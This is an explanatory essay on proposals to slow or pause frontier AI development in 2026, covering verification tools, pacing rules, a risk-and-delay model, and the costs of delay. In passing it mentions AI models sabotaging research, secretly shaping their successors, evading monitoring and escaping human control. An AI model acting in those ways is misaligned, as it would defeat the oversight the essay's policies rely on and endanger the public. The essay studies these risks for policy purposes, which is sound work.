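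By the summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories wrote that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed it within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

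These statements are weaker evidence than they seem. Even a company in a prisoner's dilemma would like its rivals to stop, so it has reason to promise that it would stop too. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was a bid to shape regulation in their favour or an election-season stunt. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation to act on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

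The companies' agreement also leaves out China. Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian governments allowed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause altogether because he was sure China would not join one. If China pulled ahead, he said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "then nothing else matters". In Carlsmith's example, someone who values a world led by China that little would face a prisoner's dilemma and would want to rush even if China held back.

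In December, Amodei said he would support only a verifiable global pause that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but thought the United States should try (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*). He estimated that a global pause could give safety researchers at least another year or two.

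Anthropic had announced the week before that it would wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors. The delay is a small sacrifice, but it can give competitors better evidence of the company's willingness to slow down than a mere promise to stop if they do.

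## Preparing the means to slow AI development

A government can postpone a dam simply by not building it. Advanced AI is harder to postpone because companies in several countries are building it, and each will hesitate to slow down unless it can check that the others have slowed too. A joint slowdown isn't an option until someone can verify and enforce it, so governments and companies first have to decide whether to fund the means of doing that.

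The tools for slowing AI development can be worth building even if governments will probably never use them. Suppose the tools for a verified slowdown cost 2, and there is a 10% chance that AI will prove so dangerous that a slowdown would be worth 100. If the tools have a one-in-three chance of working when governments need them, their expected value is about 3.3, more than they cost. But this justifies building them now only if they take a long time to build. If engineers could build them in a few weeks, it would be better to wait until the danger was clear.

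### From asking for the option to asking to use it

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made the case for having the option to slow AI development in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. They described the company's progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. By May, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Favaro and Clark caution that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

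The option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, would be usable only if leading companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions and each could confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have verified arms treaties, but building the equipment and the trust took decades, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

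Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. It could pause alone immediately, but thinks this would mainly change which company led. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) described Anthropic as urging a global pause, which confuses wanting the option to pause with wanting to use it.

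Employees of the leading AI companies made a similar request in their 28 July petition, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI capability advances. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, so that AI development could be slowed if necessary.

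The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and three Anthropic co-founders as signatories. Both companies endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

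The Decoder noted that the signatories do not agree with each other and that the text does not call for a pause. This probably helped the text attract support, because someone who expects to need a slowdown next year and someone who expects never to need one can both want the tools.

By September, some supporters wanted to use the option. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote a letter urging companies to pace development together, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that he wanted a slowdown partly because AI had been advancing so quickly since about the summer. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

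### Measures worth taking even if the danger is small

A week after the July statement, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a plan for what the government could do. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, found good evidence that AI was doing a growing share of AI research. They thought it much less clear how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They still favoured preparing, and proposed that any early measure should:

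- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves small
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

The third criterion deals with the main weakness of the opening example, which is that nobody knows whether the chance of needing a slowdown is 10% or 0.1%. If the tools brought other benefits worth 2, they would be worth building at either probability. Several of the 23 measures that Fist and colleagues recommend would bring other benefits. Better cyber defences would help against today's hackers, and an early-warning system for new pathogens, which would cost $80 million a year, would help against natural epidemics. Fist and colleagues also want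 Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing AI, at least $84 million a year.

Verification has fewer other uses, so the case for it depends more on the danger. Fist and colleagues describe four approaches:

- **Meters in data centres.** Training a model and running it for customers draw power in different patterns, so a meter could help to tell them apart.
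- **Secure chips.** A chip could report facts about the work it is doing without revealing the data.
- **Spot checks.** An inspector could rerun a small sample of a company's computations to see whether they match what it declared.
- **AI inspectors.** A trusted AI system could examine confidential records, report only whether the company had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory.

None of these methods is mature. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on them. A cluster of chips for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. Some verification equipment would also give hackers another way into a data centre.

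Fist and colleagues think the US could probably enforce limits on its own companies today by threatening legal action. An international agreement would be harder to enforce. Without better technology, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, and "pacing" could become a pause. Better tools would let them restrict only the most dangerous work, making a slowdown cheaper and easier to check.

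Seven of the 23 measures aim to extend America's lead over China, for example through tighter controls on chips and more electricity for data centres. Fist and colleagues argue that a lead of more than two years, instead of about eight months, would give the US time to be careful. But tighter chip controls could make China less willing to join the kind of agreement the verification tools are meant for.

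### Four rules and what inspectors would have to see

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published more detailed proposals in the same week. Its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four rules for American companies.

| Rule | Example | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
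| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | What each share does, and whether the company publishes its safety research |
| Limit on the models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models the company uses, and whether their work counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Under 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

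A pause is the simplest kind of slowdown to check, though companies could still stockpile training data for later and engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

Minimum shares for safety research are hard to define because much of that research also makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then bear the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors. But companies might also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so the group suggests starting with a share of about 5%.

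A rule limiting research to older models has its largest effect when AI is improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept the rule because they expect it to change little. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor.

The AI Futures Project considers a cap on risk the best rule in principle because the other three control only the speed of progress. Under a cap, a company could qualify to advance by adopting a safer design. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the risk in advance, and the regulator would average their estimates. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares are less vulnerable to such pressure and abuse because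 they are the same for every company.

A limit of 1% a month is also very loose by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The group believes the US could impose some pacing almost immediately, starting with the pause, but recommends trying out all four rules first. Its members agree that strict pacing should begin at about the time AI can fully automate software engineering, but disagree about whether it should begin now.

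### What outsiders can measure

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has already tried some of this work. In the autumn of 2026, it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations had access to that evidence but remained unsure how to interpret much of it.

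The risk cap may fail because it depends on outsiders trusting a judgement they can't check. Inspectors may also struggle to keep up with AI progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Companies have begun to publish their own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations.

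In November, Pachocki published a record of the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before it learns specific skills through reinforcement learning. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This resembles an adaptive speed limit, but the companies would set it themselves.

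Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss record and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks of using it as a limit. Loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A company can also change its score by altering how it trains or tests the model. Finally, a limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

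A Japanese summary of the post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3, at about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored lower on an index of capability, at 137 against 149. A rule based on loss alone would have restricted the weaker model first. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including models' ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others.

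### Limiting both risk and delay

Even with perfect inspection, a regulator might be unable to keep its promises. A cap on monthly risk may force long delays, but a country that wants to stay ahead of a rival can wait only so long. Gan built a model in November 2026 to test whether a regulator can guarantee both a cap and a deadline.

The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task arrives 18 months later, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI along the way. The regulator caps this risk at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Development can therefore last at most 30 months.

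Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. Let H be the final model's monthly hazard without that knowledge, c the cap, and g the rate at which research reduces hazard if it gets all the computing power. The research then needs at least

ln(H/c) / g

months, where ln is the natural logarithm. The final model's hazard is about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. At Gan's central estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. That fits within the 30 available. If research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and no rule could keep both promises.

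The outcome therefore depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. The minimum is 57% of Gan's central estimate, and even that assumes safety research gets all the computing power for the full 30 months.

Gan's more realistic plan is "learn, then replay". For 12 months, the company stops advancing AI and devotes all its computing power to safety. It then follows the same path of development as before, a year late. Total computing power doubles every six months, so after a year this takes an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half. The rest still goes to safety research.

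Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the central estimate. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the central case. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for (central estimate = 100%) | Can it guarantee both promises? | Five-year services lost |
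|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes, with 12 months of learning first | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning first | 4.1% |

Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, and the five-year loss is as low as 13% only because AI services become much more valuable later. The model doesn't cover whether a company could survive that long without revenue.

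The last two rows also show what better information could be worth. A regulator with evidence that productivity was at least as high as the central estimate could cut the cost from 13% to 4.1%. A way to measure whether safety research works is therefore worth preparing, along with meters and inspectors.

Rules that fix how a company uses its computing power settle the dates of development but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's version of the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer with each dangerous model. Under a cap on risk, the dates depend on how productive safety research is. Gan's simulated cap delays development by 25 months if that productivity is half its central value, and by 52 months if it is a quarter.

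Bostrom recommends pausing after developers achieve AGI, when safety research may be more productive. But in Gan's central case, an immediate 12-month pause works best, cutting the risk from 75% to 15%. If later models tripled the productivity of safety research and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best pause would start after about nine months. It would leave a risk of 27%, only slightly lower than the 30% from pausing at once. A pause that began in the final month or so would raise the risk, because the existing model would already be very dangerous.

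The main inputs, including the 18 months, the 75% and the year's lead, are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. Gan also derived the central estimate of productivity from the group's guess that strict regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. Other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower, with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Using a lower figure leaves the 57% and the 69% unchanged only because Gan lowers the cap in proportion.

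A monthly cap can also allow a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's cap for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The 8% figure comes from a plan that keeps the hazard well below the cap most of the time. That plan assumes that early safety research remains fully useful for later models. If the research lost half its value, learning first would require productivity above the central estimate.

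### The case against building the tools

Like much insurance, the tools in the opening example are worth buying even though nobody needs them nine times out of ten. A more serious concern than waste is that governments may need the tools and fail to use them. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to wait for a clear sign of danger may change its mind or recognise the sign too late. Trial runs and thresholds set in advance would reduce this risk, and Fist and colleagues recommend agreeing on such thresholds now.

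Others fear the opposite, that governments would slow AI without good reason once they could. Delay also does harm, some of it permanent. If an unnecessary slowdown would cost 20 in the opening example, the tools stop being worth their price when the chance of such a slowdown, given that AI proves safe, is above about 7%. Anthropic asked for the option in June, and in September its chief executive, Amodei, called for using it. This gives the concern some support, although he pointed to new evidence.

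Fist and colleagues reply that governments may overreact even without the tools. After a frightening incident, politicians might ban new data centres, which would block useful AI along with dangerous AI. So only the increase in the chance of an unnecessary slowdown should count against the tools. A narrow, well-planned limit would also do less damage than a ban.

The third worry is that a pause could benefit the company in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. If all computing power had to serve customers, the company with the best model could keep selling it while nobody was allowed to build a better one.

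Independent inspectors would answer part of this objection if the companies could not decide what the inspectors publish. The design of the limit also matters. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability arrives. Under such a limit, companies below the level could keep improving their models, so the leader would lose some of its advantage by stopping first.

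## What a delay in AI development could make irreversible

A government that waits a year before flooding a valley still has the valley, but if governments slow AI development, some things may be permanently lost by the time they are ready to resume. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some of these harms, such as a recession, would pass, but others could be permanent. Several of the potentially permanent ones depend more on how governments carry out a delay than on how long it lasts.

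### Deaths that better medicine would have prevented

Deaths that occur during a delay cannot be reversed. About 60 million people die each year, so if a successful superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, delaying it by a year could result in almost that many additional deaths.

Bostrom and Carlsmith disagree about how much weight this deserves. Bostrom gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Carlsmith divides the 60 million deaths by the world's 8 billion people and gets 0.75%. If the launch risk is 20%, another year of delay is worthwhile for people alive today when it lowers that risk by more than 2 percentage points using Bostrom's figure, or 0.6 points using Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's figure is a better guide to a short delay because it is the share of people who would die during it. Bostrom's becomes more accurate over several decades, as today's young population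 ages.

The loss would be smaller if a pause covered only the most dangerous systems and left medical AI alone. Carlsmith suspects that narrower AI tools would deliver less than their advocates hope. Bostrom doubts that such tools could reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. But he writes that if people knew age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, postponing superintelligence for 50 years would carry the same risk of death as postponing it for less than ten years does today.

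### A lead lost to a less careful rival

A country that pauses alone may fall behind. It could catch up later, unless its rival has already used superintelligence to make its lead permanent. Carlsmith worries that authoritarian governments could gain lasting military and economic dominance this way, and thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that pausing involves this trade-off.

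A leading AI developer that pauses for less time than its lead is still ahead when it resumes. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months. A joint pause could last longer without changing anyone's relative position.

Restarting is harder after a joint pause between countries than after a pause within one country. Within one country, a company can show a regulator confidential evidence that its next model is safe. With an international inspectorate, each side would suspect some inspectors of spying for the other, and a country that applied to resume might give away its methods. Carlsmith thinks this could be a serious obstacle to an agreement, since the leading country might have to give up much of its lead to get approval. The memory-erasing AI inspectors that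 Fist and colleagues describe might help if both sides trusted them.

### Progress that piles up during a pause

Chips and training methods may keep improving while large AI projects are paused. When the pause ends, developers could use all the accumulated progress at once. Bostrom warns that this "overhang" could make AI advance more abruptly and dangerously than steady development would, and that people would have had less chance to adapt to weaker systems first.

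Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, reaching the same performance after a four-year pause would take 1/64 of the computing power needed at the start. A secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, with fewer people working on it and fewer chips for experiments. It might also speed up as AI does more of the research. If the halving time fell to four months, the project with a hundredth of the computing power could catch up in a little over two years.

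Regulators could prevent an abrupt restart by raising the limits in steps, as under an adaptive speed limit. Carlsmith prefers ongoing controls of this kind to a single long pause. Regulators could also tighten the limits on computing power as methods improve.

But discoveries can't be undone, and each one reduces the number of chips needed for dangerous work, which makes them easier to hide. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, where no government can control it. Carlsmith expects limits on computing power to work for at least a few years but doubts they could hold for decades. The overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a long pause than to a short one.

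### Power that the enforcers keep

Carlsmith worries most that a pause could give too much power to whoever enforces it. This is less of a problem within a country, because a regulator can approve AI systems without controlling any, as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them.

No neutral body has the authority to enforce a delay on the United States and China. Governments might therefore merge their AI projects, or one country might use military superiority to stop everyone else. Policing research methods as well as chips would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI development from companies to armed forces, with less openness and democratic oversight.

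A government that controlled the only advanced AI might be almost impossible to remove, so this loss could last as long as the disaster the pause was meant to prevent. But an unrestrained race could also concentrate power in the hands of the winner. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, making their work public and setting dates on which their powers expire. He also warns that extra time may help less with this problem than with safety research. Researchers rarely lose what they have learned about safety, but power can become more concentrated during a pause.

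### A temporary ban that never ends

Bostrom also fears that a short pause could become a "permaban", so that humanity never gets the benefits of superintelligence. This could happen without anyone intending it. People might postpone the launch each time the date arrived. Or the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then they would have been replaced by healthy successors who also preferred to wait.

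The danger depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom compares three.

| Kind of pause | How it ends | Risk that it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | Low |
| A government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Higher, especially after a popular campaign against AI |
| Countries agree on a worldwide ban | The members lift it or it breaks down | Highest if enforcement is tight, because nobody could continue elsewhere |

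Carlsmith thinks humanity could not give up superintelligence permanently even if it wanted to, because enforcement would be too imperfect. Better enforcement would give more reason to fear a permanent ban and less reason to fear secret projects. Because these two failures mostly exclude each other, a critic who treats both as likely outcomes of the same pause overstates the case against it.

Evidence on ordinary laws gives Bostrom's worry some support. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 American state policies decided in close referendums since 1900, as described in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). Policies that barely passed and policies that barely failed started with almost the same support, so comparing them shows how much the vote itself matters. A century later, just under 80% of those that passed were in force, compared with just under 40%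 of those that failed. Freitas-Groff attributes this to people losing interest after the vote. Policies that continue to attract interest are somewhat less persistent, and a ban on advanced AI would probably be one of them.

Congress also finds it hard to undo its own work. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa reports that he and Nate Birkhead sorted 60 years of bills into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass. Repeals are most likely to succeed within ten years of a law's enactment, before its beneficiaries have organised to defend it.

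However, Ragusa counts only formal repeals, and Congress can also amend a law, stop funding it or let it lapse. After the 2016 elections, Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, but they cut its penalty for not having health insurance to zero. Limits on AI may be easier to remove than a welfare programme, because the costs of the limits would fall on a few rich companies with a strong reason to lobby, while everyone would share the benefits.

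### Waiting to regulate

Some opponents of early AI laws use option value to argue for delaying the laws instead of the technology. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulators hold a real option. They can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know which problems are real. Any assessment of a new rule should therefore count the flexibility that the government loses by adopting it.

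Rinehart adds that waiting would not leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already apply to AI, and points to consumer protection law and the power to recall products.

This reasoning treats the law as the irreversible step, like flooding the valley. But companies keep acting while the government waits, and some of what they do may be harder to undo than a law.

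The clearest example is the release of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can change the model or withdraw it. Once it publishes them, anyone can copy them and train the model further, including to remove its safeguards. The company can take down its own copy and a government can punish misuse, but neither can be sure of deleting every other copy. The largest models need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them, but this limit weakens as chips and methods improve.

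Suppose a rule against publishing a model's weights would cost society 1 a year for 20 years in lost research and competition. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and everyone will know in a year whether it is. If it is dangerous and the weights are already public, the damage will be 100. If the company has kept the model on its own servers, a similar rule on its use would also cost 1 a year. Without that rule, a dangerous model would do 5 in damage in the first year, after which the government could restrict it. The table shows the expected cost of each policy, without discounting.

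| How the company offers the model | Permanent rule now | Rule now, dropped if the model proves harmless | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| It publishes the weights | 20 | 2.9 | 10 |
| It keeps the model on its own servers | 20 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Rinehart's advice is right in the second row, where the government can still correct its mistake after a year. In the first row, waiting is better than a rule that nobody can repeal, but much worse than one that lapses when it is no longer needed. If repeal is possible but uncertain, regulating at once is better than waiting when the chance of repeal is above about 58%. An expiry date helps because opponents then don't need a majority to remove the rule.

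Legislators have already reversed one prominent AI law. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in May 2024 that was due to start in February 2026, and later postponed it to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement with lighter duties, so the original will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to wider concern about over-regulation and notes that European Union bodies agreed the same month to delay their own AI Act.

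One state's experience isn't enough to tell how often AI laws will be reversed. Colorado also acted before its law took effect, when few people had come to depend on it. But its example is a reason not to treat every early AI law as permanent.

For existential risks, Rinehart considers detection more important than prevention. Detection helps only if there is still time to act on the warning, and there may not be once a model's weights have been published or a system has escaped control. His point does support laws that require companies to test their models and report what they find. Such laws close off few choices and produce some of the information he wants regulators to wait for.

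### A few years against a permanent loss

The strongest argument for delay is that a few years matter very little compared with humanity's entire future. If people could flourish for a billion years, raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified if they made human extinction less likely. Carlsmith argues that anyone who accepts that humanity might survive only by slowing down, but refuses to slow down, is in effect planning for everyone to die if slowing down proves necessary.

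Unlike Bostrom's 2026 models, this argument gives future generations about as much weight as people alive today. It also assumes that delay lowers the total risk and that the only loss is time.

The last assumption matters most, because a view that treats a delay of ten million years as a small loss has to take even a slight chance of a permanent loss seriously. Suppose a five-year pause would cut the launch risk from 20% to 15%, while other dangers carried a 0.1% yearly chance of destroying humanity. The chance of a good future would rise from 80% to nearly 85%. But if the pause also had about a 5% chance of ending in a permanent ban or a lasting dictatorship, and these were as bad as extinction, the gain would disappear. If the pause cut the launch risk only to 19%, a chance of about 0.7% would cancel the gain.

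A race could also end in dictatorship, so only the amount by which a pause increases these dangers counts against it. Many people would also consider a world without superintelligence far better than extinction, which would make a larger chance of a permanent ban acceptable.

Carlsmith concludes that a well-coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence for several years. But he disagrees with advocates who would continue a pause until someone could prove that AI was safe. Under the launch rule, a background risk of 0.1% a year justifies ending the pause once another year of research would lower the launch risk by less than about 0.1 percentage points.
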